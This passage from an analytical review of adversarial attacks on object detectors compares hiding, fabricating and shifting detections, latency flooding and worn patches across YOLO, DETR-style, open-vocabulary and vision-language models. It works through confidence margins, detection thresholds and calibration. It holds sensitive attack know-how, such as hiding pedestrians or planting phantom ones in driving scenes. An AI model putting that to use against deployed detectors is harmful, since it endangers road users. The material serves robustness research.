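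Here mᵢ is the score margin of candidate i in logits and ‖gᵢ‖ is its slope. The first line assumes that the boxes do not move.

Many detectors divide a 640 by 640 image into grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. One candidate per cell makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives this number for YOLOv10 and YOLO26. If a photograph has five objects with ten candidates on each, the other 8,350 are background. If each of those independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being within the attacker's reach, the chance that at least one was within reach would be above 99.9%. For a detector with only 300 candidates, such as the transformer RT-DETR, it would be about 26%. Real candidates aren't independent, because neighbouring cells respond to nearly the same pixels, so the true effect of having more candidates is smaller.

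The number of candidates that could become the false detection depends on what the attacker wants. A detector trained on COCO gives every candidate a score for each of 80 classes. A 64-by-64-pixel square covers 1% of the image and 84 cells (64 + 16 + 4).

| Attacker's goal | Scores that could cross t |
|---|---|
| any class, anywhere | 672,000 |
| a chosen class, anywhere | 8,400 |
| any class, in a chosen 64-pixel square | 6,720 |
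| a chosen class, in that square | 84 |

An attacker who wants any false detection can use the candidate box closest to the threshold, but one who wants a phantom pedestrian in a particular lane is limited to the candidates there, which may all score close to zero. Published fabrication rates mix these two goals, so they are hard to compare with each other and with suppression rates.

### A chosen place and class

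*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the hardest version, an "appearing" attack that perturbs the image to make the detector report an object of a randomly chosen class in a background region. The detector was Faster R-CNN, with a defence that looks for objects that don't fit their surroundings, such as a speed limit sign at an intersection. A plain attack targeted only the detector, and an adaptive one targeted both the detector and the defence. Both could change each pixel value by at most 10, presumably out of 255. The table shows how often the detector was fooled, whether or not the defence caught the attack.

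| Attack | VOC, suppression | VOC, fabrication | COCO, suppression | COCO, fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, whole image | 98.57% | 90.51% | 97.27% | 78.13% |
| Adaptive, whole image | 98.57% | 68.20% | 90.82% | 66.36% |
| Adaptive, target region only | 88.63% | 34.54% | 90.82% | 43.14% |

In the last row, the success rate on PASCAL VOC is 54 points higher for suppression than for fabrication, compared with 8 points higher under the plain attack. Having to satisfy the defence as well lowered the success rate of fabrication by 22 points and did not change that of suppression. Restricting the attack to the target region lowered fabrication by another 34 points and suppression by 10.

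Yin and colleagues explain that a new object tends to clash with its surroundings, while a missing one generally doesn't. An attack on the whole image can change the surroundings to match. In one of their examples, a mislabelling attack turned a car into a television and part of the parking lot into a table. An attack limited to one region can't change the surroundings. The 34.54% is therefore the success rate for fabrication that must also get past a particular defence, and the rate against an undefended detector would probably be higher. The paper gives no result for the plain attack on the target region alone, which would show how much of the loss comes from the smaller area.

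Some of the suppression figures look odd. The COCO rate is 90.82% whether the attack can change the whole image or only the target, and the VOC rate, 88.63%, is the same as the paper's rate for whole-image mislabelling. The text repeats the VOC figures, so they aren't just misprints in one table, but they could be a copying error. An error of a few points wouldn't close the gap.

The gap that remains under the plain attack, 8 points on VOC and 19 on COCO, is what we would expect from the margins. Faster R-CNN scores each region with a softmax over the classes and the background. If it gives a patch of road 0.95 for background and splits the rest evenly among VOC's 20 classes, each class gets 0.0025. At a threshold of 0.70, which Chow and colleagues give as the detector's default, an attack has to raise a chosen class by 6.8 logits to create a false detection. To remove a detection that scores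 0.9, it has to lower the score by only 1.35 logits. These scores are invented, but a random class on a random piece of background will nearly always start far below the threshold.

ADC tells us little about boxes just below the threshold. It shows that attackers can often fabricate objects from poor starting points, but it reports no clean scores, so we can't tell whether better starting points help. Li and Shafto found that mislabelling isn't consistently easier when the detector already gives the intended class a fairly high probability, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

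### False boxes anywhere

The fabrication attack by Chow and colleagues doesn't choose a place or a class. The paper gives mean average precision under attack, again with a cap of 0.031:

| Detector and dataset | Clean | Suppression | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, VOC | 83.43% | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV1, VOC | 71.84% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11% | 5.54% | 0.57% |
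| SSD512, VOC | 79.83% | 6.23% | 0.50% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37% | 0.14% | 1.24% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, COCO | 54.16% | 0.41% | 1.46% |

Average precision ranks the boxes of each class by confidence, and a false box lowers it only if it ranks above a true one. If 99 false boxes outrank the only true box, precision at the true box's rank is 1%. A false box that barely clears the threshold ranks near the bottom, so it lowers average precision very little. The fall to near zero therefore means that the attack raised many false boxes above the true ones, or disturbed the true boxes as well. Either way, the budget was far larger than the smallest that would produce a false detection, so we can't tell from these results whether boxes just below the threshold are easier to raise.

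These results also can't settle whether fabrication is easier than suppression. Fabrication did more damage on four of the six detectors here, but suppression did more on four of five in the earlier paper, *TOG*. The fabrication attack in *TOG* raised the whole training loss, including the terms for box position and class, while the one in the later paper raised only the objectness term.

For their survey, Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the attacks and ran them on COCO for ten steps with a budget of 10/255. Suppression did more damage than fabrication on both detectors they tried. YOLOv3's mean average precision fell from 52.8% to 32.1% under suppression and to 38.3% under fabrication, while Faster R-CNN's fell from 58.1% to 40.2% and 45.0%. (The survey gives the last drop as 14.77%, but 45.0 is 22.5% below 58.1.) The damage to YOLOv3 was much smaller than Chow and colleagues found with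 a smaller budget, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may differ from those of the original papers. Mean average precision is also a poor way to compare the two goals, because each true box that disappears lowers it, while a false box may not.

### Flooding the detector with boxes

Latency attacks are more relevant to this question because they try to slow the system down by pushing as many candidate boxes as possible over the threshold. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes it receives.

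In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked YOLOv5s, a small detector with 25,200 candidates per image, using 1,000 COCO photographs. On the clean image with the median running time, the detector passed 28 boxes to non-maximum suppression, which kept 3. On the attacked image with the median running time, it passed 24,000, and non-maximum suppression kept 2,250.

The attack thus lifted about 95% of all candidates over the threshold. Most of them presumably scored close to zero on the clean image, since *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending against such attacks, notes that the first confidence filter removes most of the irrelevant background boxes. Starting just below the threshold therefore made almost no difference, and ranking candidates by clean score could at best separate out the 5% that did not cross.

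The budget was 15, but its units depend on the norm. As an L2 norm on pixel values from 0 to 1, it would equal changing every value by about 3.5/255, and as a cap on each value it would be 15/255. At the invented slope of 200, a cap of 15/255 would easily allow an attack to raise even a candidate scoring 0.001 above the threshold, whereas changing every value by 3.5/255 would not be enough for one scoring 0.01.

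Chen and colleagues report that Phantom Sponges, an earlier attack that adds one fixed perturbation to every image, produced about 9,000 boxes with a budget of 30 and kept 77% of the original detections. With a budget of 70, it produced about 19,000 boxes and kept 18%. This increase is expected if candidates lie at different distances from the threshold, but the totals don't show which candidates crossed at 30 and which only at 70. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that Groundswell, a newer attack, similarly raised the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000.

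Gu and colleagues worked with detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression, so they instead flooded the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame. For each detector, they trained one perturbation, capped at 8/255, and added it unchanged to 593 new frames of driving video. The confidence threshold was 0.25.

| Detector | Candidates | Detections per frame, clean | Detections per frame, attacked |
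|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 8,400 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 8,400 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| RT-DETR | 300 | 22.8 | 65.4 |

These attacks added far fewer false boxes than those on YOLOv5s, partly because a perturbation that has to work on every frame is weaker than one made for a single image. RT-DETR gained the most boxes, although it has 28 times fewer candidates than the other two. The number of candidates therefore matters less than the simple calculation assuming independent chances implied, at least when the attacker wants many false boxes rather than one.

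Gu and colleagues attribute RT-DETR's larger increase in detections to its denser clean output. That would fit the prediction about near misses if a detector that reports many boxes also has many just below the threshold. This seems plausible, but they didn't count the boxes below the threshold. Clean density can't be the whole explanation, since YOLO26 and YOLOv10 start with almost the same number of detections and YOLOv10 gains more than twice as many. The increase also depends on the particular perturbation. A second one, trained for RT-DETR with the same cap, gave only 36.8 detections per frame.

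Some of the added boxes could be real objects that the detector had narrowly missed, and the study doesn't report precision or recall. A small check suggests that the optimization matters, not just the size of the change. On six frames, YOLOv10's count was 7.5 on the clean frames, 7.3 to 7.7 with random noise at the same cap, and 10.5 with the optimized perturbation.

### False detections that need no higher score

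Some candidates can become false detections without any rise in confidence. Non-maximum suppression deletes many boxes that already score above t, and they reappear if they stop overlapping the higher-scoring box that suppressed them. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) exploits this by shrinking the boxes. The attack raised the share of false boxes among the detections to 99.9% and reduced mean average precision to 0.

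In the street photograph from the start, box B scores 0.60 and duplicates the near pedestrian's box A. If an attack shrinks B until its IoU with A is 0.5 or less, the detector reports two people where there is one. The difficulty of this attack depends on how far B's IoU with A is above 0.5, not on how far B's score is from the threshold. A list of the candidates just under t would therefore miss this kind of potential false detection in any detector that uses non-maximum suppression.

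### Which candidates cross first

None of these studies reports fabrication success by clean score, and neither do Navaratnarajah and colleagues, whose attack also adds detections. The standard measures that Nguyen and colleagues list would not show how success varies with clean score either. The claim that boxes just below the threshold are the easiest to turn into false detections is based on the first-order estimate and on the growth in the number of false detections as the perturbation budget increases.

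Recording the clean score of each false box in the existing attacks wouldn't show whether boxes just below the threshold are easier to turn into false detections, because the attacks give some candidates more weight than others. In Chow and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3, the loss for a candidate with objectness C is −log(1 − C), and its derivative with respect to the objectness logit is C. At the first step, a candidate with an objectness of 0.20 therefore has 200 times as much influence on the perturbation as one with 0.001, if their slopes are equal. Boxes that the detector already reports have the most influence, although raising their scores further creates no new detections.

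Gu and colleagues' attack on the two YOLO models favours near misses even more strongly. It replaces the count of detections with a smooth version, in which a candidate scoring c contributes a sigmoid of 50 × (c − 0.25). This sigmoid is about 5,000 times steeper at a score of 0.24 than at 0.05, so the attack works almost entirely on candidates close to the threshold. The smooth count didn't work well on RT-DETR, so they switched to a loss that pushes every candidate towards a score of 0.55. If near misses crossed first under the smooth count, the cause could be the loss rather than their shorter distance to the threshold.

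A fair test would attack one candidate at a time, using only that candidate's logit as the objective, and record the smallest perturbation that gets it reported. The sample would need to cover clean scores from near zero up to t and exclude duplicates and candidates on missed objects. The Kendall correlation between score margin and perturbation size would then measure how well the margin ranks candidates by how easily they become false detections at a chosen place and class. For attacks that aim to create a false detection anywhere in the image, the same data would show how often the candidate with the smallest margin also needs the smallest perturbation.

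## What changes when the threshold or the detector changes?

Raising the confidence threshold t narrows the score margin of every reported detection without changing its score. Researchers can therefore run the same attacked images through a detector at several thresholds and see how suppression of the same objects varies with the margin. Comparing two detectors is harder because their scores are on different scales, and some newer models return boxes without scores.

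### The trade between missed and false objects

The table shows what happens to a detection that scores 0.9 and a background candidate that scores 0.05 as t rises, using the invented slope of 200 from the earlier examples.

| Threshold t | Change per pixel value that removes the detection | Change per pixel value that gets the candidate reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.2/255 | 2.4/255 |
| 0.50 | 2.8/255 | 3.8/255 |
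| 0.70 | 1.7/255 | 4.8/255 |

As the threshold t rises, the detection loses exactly as many logits of margin as the candidate gains, so the two distances add up to about 6.6/255 at every threshold. A higher t makes suppression easier and fabrication harder, and no choice of t helps against both. A higher t also removes detections without any attack. At t = 0.5, for example, the detector would not report an object scoring 0.4 on the clean image.

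Only the suppression half of this trade has been measured. *APRICOT* (2019), a study of printed adversarial patches, counts a false detection only if its confidence is above 0.30, because that is the standard threshold in a widely used detection toolkit. We can't tell from a count at one threshold how quickly fabrication gets harder as t rises. Raising t may also give little protection against a strong fabrication attack, since the false boxes that *TOG* produced on SSD300 all had high confidence.

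### Patches worn by a person

The broadest sweep is in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, in which Liang, Luo and Yuan put adversarial patches on people in photographs. These are patterns that an attacker could print and wear, for example on a shirt, but Liang and colleagues only added them digitally.

They trained one patch for each model on 1,324 photographs that each show exactly one person. The patch sits at the centre of the person, and its side is half the shorter side of the person's box. For an ordinary detector, training adjusted the patch to lower the highest person score under random rotations and small brightness changes. They then tested the patches on 331 other photographs.

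Any patch might hide a person simply by covering part of the body. To control for this, Liang and colleagues put a plain grey patch in the same place and kept only the photographs in which the model still detected the person, with an IoU of at least 0.5. Their conditional attack success rate is the share of those photographs in which the adversarial patch makes the model miss the person. If a model detects the person in 300 photographs with grey patches and misses the person in 100 of those with adversarial patches, the rate is 33%.

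The table gives this rate, in per cent, at each threshold the study tested. The last three detectors are open-vocabulary models, which detect the objects named in a text prompt. GDINO is short for Grounding DINO. The default threshold was 0.5 for the first three detectors and 0.3 for the others.

| Threshold t | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
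| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | – | – | – |

Success rose with t on all six detectors, as expected from the margin idea, but part of the rise follows from how success is counted. The patch is the same at every threshold, so raising t can turn a found person into a missed one in a given photograph, but never the reverse. Over a fixed set of photographs, the success rate therefore could not fall as t rose.

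A higher t also shrinks the set, though, because it excludes people the detector no longer finds behind the grey patch, who have the narrowest margins. Suppose one person scores 0.9 behind the grey patch and 0.6 behind the adversarial one, while another scores 0.4 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.25, both count and the attack hides the second, so success is 50%. At 0.5, only the first counts and the detector still finds that person, so success is 0%. The success rate therefore did not have to rise with the threshold as it does in the table, but the rates within a column are for different groups of people.

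The size of the rise is more informative than its direction because it roughly shows where people's scores end up under the patch. YOLO11s lost two thirds of the people even at t = 0.1, so the patch pushed most scores too low for the choice of t to matter much. GDINO-Tiny lost almost nobody at 0.1 and most people at 0.4. If roughly the same photographs count at both thresholds, about three quarters of the people ended up with scores between the two, so whether the attack worked on them depended on t.

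These results come from a large, visible patch. On a person whose box is 100 by 250 pixels, the patch covers 50 by 50 pixels, a tenth of the box, and each pixel in it can change by any amount. The first-order estimate assumes a small change, so it gives no useful distance here. Some failures also don't come from a score falling below the threshold t. At its default threshold, GDINO-Tiny returned no box in 49.4% of the counted photographs, but in another 14.2% it returned a box on the patch or somewhere else.

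### Sweeps with other attacks

Testing the same objects at every threshold keeps the denominator fixed. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues do this with about 120 high-confidence pedestrians. An earlier attack that they reproduced hid about 95% of the group at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. It left most of the pedestrians with scores between those two values, so a detector with its threshold at 0.5 would still find about 90% of the group or more. Yong and colleagues argue that the high success rates in earlier infrared papers often depend on a high threshold.

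The success of their own attack, a shape cut from heat-blocking material, also depended on the confidence threshold in outdoor tests. When a person carrying it walked 25 to 35 metres from the camera, YOLOv3 missed the person 11% of the time at a threshold of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.5.

Attack success depends less on the threshold in *CDUPatch* (2025), which tests coloured patches on vehicles seen from drones. Success against YOLOv5 rose from 64.0% at a threshold of 0.3 to 75.6% at 0.7. The paper calculates success as the drop in the number of detected objects divided by the number detected on clean images. The clean-image count also changes with the threshold, and a new false detection could cancel out a vehicle that disappeared.

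Patches can't show how the size of a small perturbation depends on the threshold t. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* is more relevant because it makes only faint changes to the image. On one example photograph, 90 steps were enough to remove every detection at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.25 the detector still reported boxes, although they had become inaccurate. One photograph isn't enough to establish the effect.

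In the same paper, attacks on YOLOv8 models of several sizes needed more distortion to reach a 97% success rate when the threshold was lower. This agrees with the first-order estimate, but the paper's distortion is one minus the correlation between the original and altered images, not the L∞ or L2 norm of the perturbation. A lower threshold also gives the attack more boxes to remove, so wider margins may explain only part of the extra distortion.

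### What average precision hides

Average precision covers all thresholds, but it depends on confidence scores only through their ranking. It can therefore stay the same when an attack makes a detector miss more objects at the threshold a user has chosen. Suppose a detector scores three pedestrians 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and one false box 0.05. An attack lowers the pedestrians' scores to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. They still rank above the false box, so average precision is 100% before and after, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector goes from finding all three pedestrians to finding none.

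Fabrication can also leave average precision unchanged. If an attack instead raises the false box's confidence from 0.05 to 0.60, the box still ranks below the pedestrians and average precision stays at 100%. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector now reports an object that isn't there.

Yong and colleagues measured something close to the first case. Their adversarial shapes lowered the pedestrians' average confidence on YOLOv3 by about 0.72, but average precision fell only from 100% to 91%. Average precision fell to 30% on RetinaNet and 21% on Faster R-CNN, so the attack also changed the order of the boxes on those detectors. Average precision alone would make YOLOv3 look almost unaffected.

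Some papers compute average precision only from boxes that score at least 0.5. Yong and colleagues object that this can exaggerate the damage, but the truncated figure is arguably more relevant to a user who sets t to 0.5 and so never sees the lower-scoring boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a similar argument by Oksuz and colleagues that researchers must judge a deployed detector at its operating threshold.

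### Why 0.5 means different things in different detectors

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that half of the boxes scoring 0.5 match a real object. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), researchers have found deep-network detectors to be miscalibrated, both on data like their training data and on other data.

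The training loss affects how far a detection's confidence lies above the threshold. Suppose that 90% of the candidates with a certain appearance are people. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is lowest if the detector scores these candidates 0.90. Focal loss, which RetinaNet uses to give easy examples less weight, is lowest at about 0.69 with its usual focusing parameter of 2, ignoring its separate class weights. With a threshold of 0.5, the same candidates are therefore 2.2 logits above the threshold under cross-entropy and 0.8 logits above it under focal loss. The detector trained with focal loss isn't necessarily easier to attack, because the loss may also make its logits less sensitive to changes in the image.

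Processing after the network can also affect calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN was overconfident about giraffes and elephants with the usual filtering of boxes but not without it.

In open-vocabulary detectors, the score measures how well a region matches the prompt, so it depends on the user's words. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, searched for cowpea flowers in photographs of real fields. Changing the prompt from "a flower" to "a closed bud" raised the mean average precision of the detector OWLv2 from near zero to 0.35. On YOLO-World, adding an empty prompt as an extra class removed many false boxes, because the empty class competed with the real prompt for weak candidates. Lundqvist and colleagues compare this to raising the decision boundary. Changing the prompts can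 therefore change a candidate's margin even when the image, the detector and t stay the same.

Researchers who tune the threshold for each model end up with different values:

- *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and chose 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World.
- *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that about 0.3 worked best for three variants of DETR, but that a fourth, UP-DETR, needed more than 0.5.

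*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues, who point out that most evaluations fix the threshold t at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5.

Engineers can recalibrate a detector's scores after training. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a non-decreasing curve that maps each score to the fraction of boxes with that score that were correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that in Kuzucu and colleagues' tests on COCO, this simple method's calibration error was more than 7 points lower than that of Cal-DETR, a detector trained to give calibrated scores.

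Recalibration can't make a detection harder to remove, and neither can doubling every logit and moving the threshold t to match. After two detectors are recalibrated, a box scored 0.5 has the same chance of being correct in either one, but the perturbation needed to remove it can still differ. Isotonic regression can even discard information about the margin, because its curve has flat steps and all boxes on one step get the same score.

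### YOLO-World and YOLO11s

At the detectors' default thresholds, the worn patches succeeded against YOLO-World in 18.2% of the counted photographs and against YOLO11s in 78.3%. The difference between the defaults doesn't explain this gap, because YOLO-World's highest rate in the sweep, 23.1% at a threshold of 0.4, is far below YOLO11s's lowest, 67.2% at 0.1. At the threshold of 0.15 that *From Pixels to Concepts* uses for YOLO-World, the patches would presumably succeed less often than at 0.3.

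Text matching doesn't explain the gap either, because Grounding DINO also matches regions to text and its smaller version, GDINO-Tiny, failed in 63.6% of photographs. Model size doesn't consistently predict robustness. GDINO-Tiny has 172 million parameters and is much easier to attack than YOLO-World, which has 76 million. Other comparisons do favor larger models, since YOLO11s has only 9.5 million parameters and the distortion-aware attack had to alter images more to fool larger YOLOv8 models. Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness is largely a property of the individual model. YOLO-World may also look robust partly because its patch was weak, since each failure rate is only a lower limit on what a better patch could achieve.

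Changing the threshold can reverse which of two detectors is more vulnerable to the patch, so a benchmark that uses only one threshold can rank them either way. The patch succeeded less often against GDINO-Tiny than against YOLO-World at a threshold of 0.1 (4.5% vs. 11.1%), but more often at 0.2 (29.3% vs. 16.8%).

### Calibration under attack

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how an attack changes an object detector's calibration. The nearest evidence is from *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), which reports attacks on a classifier that flags AI-generated images. Under attack, the classifier was often confident and wrong, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.167 to 0.251.

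*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. An equivalent attack on a detector could shrink the margins of all its detections without removing any, so the list of reported objects would look normal.

The usual calibration measures would also fail to capture much of a suppression attack's effect because, as the 2025 review notes, a missed object has no confidence score. If an attack removed half the correct boxes and half the incorrect boxes at every score, the remaining boxes would be as well calibrated as before, even though the detector had lost half its correct detections.

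### Models that return boxes without scores

Vision-language models, which answer text prompts about images, can also locate objects, but they return boxes without confidence scores. A robot's planner therefore can't filter the boxes by threshold, and there is no score margin to measure. Liang and colleagues tested five small models of this kind and found that some were about as easy to attack as detectors, though the results depended strongly on how the model writes its answer.

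| Model | How it writes a box | Attack success | Share with no box returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | after a special marker | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | after a special marker | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | as ordinary text | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | as ordinary text | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | as ordinary text | 9.2% | 0.7% |

The first two models write a box only after a special marker, and each model always writes the most likely next piece of text. The marker therefore appears only if its logit is higher than every alternative's. The gap between the marker's logit and the best alternative's is a margin like a classifier's, and someone with access to the model's internals could compute it. This follows from the way the models write text, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether the gap predicts which boxes disappear. The gap could not explain every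 failure, because InternVL3-2B returned no box in only 4.6% of cases on street photographs from the Waymo driving dataset, but put a box on neither the person nor the patch in 29.5%.

The other three models output coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they detect the person, so the patch mostly moved the box instead of removing it. The attack lowered the likelihood of the correct box without rewarding an empty answer, so a different attack might produce more empty answers.

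For these models, the closest thing to a margin is the amount by which the box's IoU with the person exceeds the required IoU. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, attack success rose from 20.1% to 95.6% against Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 55.2% to 68.6% against PaliGemma 2-3B. A user can't compute the box's IoU in practice, because that requires knowing where the person is.

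The prompt's wording also changed the results with the same patch. Success against PaliGemma 2-3B was 55.2% with "detect all people", the prompt used to train the patch, and 39.2% with "detect all persons". Against MiniCPM-V 4.6, it rose from 9.2% with the training prompt to 42.7% with a reworded one.

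## When does a confident detection fall to a small perturbation?

A confident detection can be lost before a less confident one if its score drops so steeply that a small perturbation pushes it below the detection threshold. Confidence can also fail to predict fragility because several candidate boxes can cover one object, a box can move off its object while keeping a high score, and a score can depend on parts of the scene that an attacker is free to change. Tests of this link can also be misleading, because confidence varies with an object's size, occlusion and class, or because the attack removes nearly all detections or nearly none.

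### Several candidates on one object

In the street photograph from the start, the detector reports the near pedestrian with box A, which scores 0.72, and non-maximum suppression deletes box B, which scores 0.60. Suppose a third box, F, on the same person scores 0.50, and each pair of these boxes has an IoU above 0.5. The threshold t is 0.30.

| Boxes the attack pushes below t | Box the detector reports | Reported score |
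|---|---|---|
| none | A | 0.72 |
| A | B | 0.60 |
| A and B | F | 0.50 |
| A, B and F | none | – |

The attacker has to push down three boxes, and the output on the clean image shows only one of them.

The extra effort depends on whether the same pixel changes lower all three scores. The scores of A, B and F are 1.79, 1.25 and 0.85 logits above the threshold. For simplicity, suppose the budget limits the L2 norm and every logit has a slope of 1, so that removing one box alone takes a perturbation equal to its margin. If the three gradients point the same way, the perturbation of 1.79 that removes A also removes B and F. If they are at right angles, lowering one score doesn't change the others, so the attacker needs three separate changes with a combined size of √(1.79² + 1.25² + 0.85²), or about 2.34.

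Suppose a second pedestrian has a single box scoring 0.80, with a margin of 2.23. If A, B and F share a gradient, the person scoring 0.72 is easier to hide than the second pedestrian, as expected from the scores, but harder to hide if the three gradients are at right angles to each other.

Real gradients probably fall between these cases, closer to the first, because neighbouring grid cells respond to nearly the same pixels. Pushing A below t along its own gradient also brings B below t if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is at least 1.25/1.79, or 0.70. Redundancy should therefore reverse the order mainly between detections with similar scores, or where one object has many more candidates than another. For example, suppressing nine boxes with equal margins and unrelated gradients would take three times the perturbation needed for one.

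Attacks on real detectors can fail when they suppress only some of the candidate boxes for an object. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) warns that if an attack perturbs only some of a two-stage detector's region proposals, the detector may pick a new set and still find the object, so its attack targets the proposals densely. In *TACO* (2024), which optimizes camouflage for trucks, an early version of the attack suppressed only boxes with a high IoU with the whole truck. It missed smaller boxes on the truck's centre, and the detector still reported objects on the truck's surface. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes the same effect in driving scenes, where boxes with a lower IoU and moderate confidence can survive non-maximum suppression once an attack lowers the scores of the well-placed boxes.

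These observations, like the detection regeneration that Xu and colleagues describe, show that duplicate boxes make a detection harder to attack. None of the papers compares the number of candidate boxes on each object with the perturbation needed, so nobody has measured how often duplicates make the ranking by margin wrong. Anyone running the detector could get this number by counting the boxes above t before non-maximum suppression. Detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression, such as DETR and YOLO26, learn to give each object one box, so they probably have fewer duplicates that could replace a suppressed box.

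### A high score in the wrong place

A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the object enough, and this condition has its own margin, the clean IoU minus the required IoU. Suppose the required IoU is 0.5 and a box has the right size but lies s pixels to one side of an object 100 pixels wide. Its IoU is (100 − s)/(100 + s), which falls to 0.5 when s is about 33. A box with a clean IoU of 0.95 is about 3 pixels off and can move another 31 pixels in the same direction before it stops counting as correct. A box with a clean IoU of 0.55 is 29 pixels off and can move only 4 more, though both boxes may have a confidence of 0.9. For an object 20 pixels wide, all these distances are a fifth as large.

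Li and Shafto predicted that their untargeted attack would succeed more often on targets with a low IoU on the clean image.

Patch attacks can make a confident detection fail by shifting its box. In one photograph in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, detected a person with a score of 100% and an IoU of 0.95. Of the seven patch attacks shown on that photograph, two hid the person. The other five left a person box but reduced its IoU to between 0.44 and 0.50, just short of the 0.5 needed for a correct detection. The example doesn't include the person's score after the shift, so the score may have fallen too. Across the tests on COCO, shifting a box took a larger patch than changing the class.

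The changes can also be sparse. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) perturbs a small number of pixels around an object's outline. It treats hiding the object, relabelling it and moving its box as separate tasks, and its attack succeeds at all three.

ShiftAttack, described in a review by Winter and colleagues, moves the reported box without lowering the original box's score. It raises the confidence of a badly placed candidate until it outranks the good one, which non-maximum suppression then deletes. In the street photograph, suppose a badly placed box on the near pedestrian scores 0.55, and overlaps A by more than 0.5 and the person by less than 0.5. Its logit has to rise by 0.74 to outrank A, whereas A's logit would have to fall by 1.79 to drop below the threshold t. The relevant margin is the gap between the two candidates, which resembles a classifier's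 logit margin more than a distance to t.

Few published measures separate box shifts from other errors. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful if the IoU drops below 0.5 or the class changes. Winter and colleagues add APloc, which is average precision with all classes merged into one. Wrong labels don't affect APloc, but it still falls whether a box moves, a box disappears or false boxes appear nearby. Box shifts are well documented on detectors, but nobody has reported whether they happen less often to detections with high confidence on the clean image.

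Whether a shifted box should count as a failure also depends on how the box is used. A car can still use a box with an IoU of 0.47 to detect that there is a pedestrian ahead, but a system that estimates distance from the box's height may get the distance wrong.

### Detections that depend on their surroundings

An attacker who can change only pixels outside the object, as in Li and Shafto's experiment, has to rely on the slope over those pixels. A detection with a larger margin can then fall to a smaller perturbation than one with a smaller margin. The table uses a threshold of 0.25, a cap on the change to each pixel value, and invented slopes.

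| Detection | Margin in logits | Slope, whole image | Slope, background only | Distance, whole image | Distance, background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scores 0.9, relies on its surroundings | 3.30 | 200 | 120 | 4.2/255 | 7.0/255 |
| scores 0.4, relies on its own pixels | 0.69 | 200 | 20 | 0.9/255 | 8.8/255 |

The margin ranks the two detections correctly under an attack on the whole image but wrongly under an attack on the background. Such reversals would be exceptions if less confident detections generally rely more on their surroundings, as the causal pixels found by Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest.

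Several experiments confirm that attackers can fool a detector by changing the image outside the object. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) made YOLOv2 miss objects by adding a patch that doesn't overlap them, though smaller patches succeeded less often. Yahn and colleagues' attack learns over its ten steps where to concentrate the perturbation, starting with the main objects and then spreading to other areas, including the sky above a boat in one photograph. Neither paper breaks down its results by confidence on the clean image.

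### Scores that went straight to zero

The most detailed data on how scores change with the background come from *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), which involves no attacker. The study pasted objects cut from COCO photographs onto other natural scenes that contained no detectable objects, then tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three transformer detectors at a threshold of 0.25. In photographs with one object, misses rose by 90% (Deformable DETR) to 227% (Faster R-CNN), and the number of reported boxes fell by 31% to 44%.

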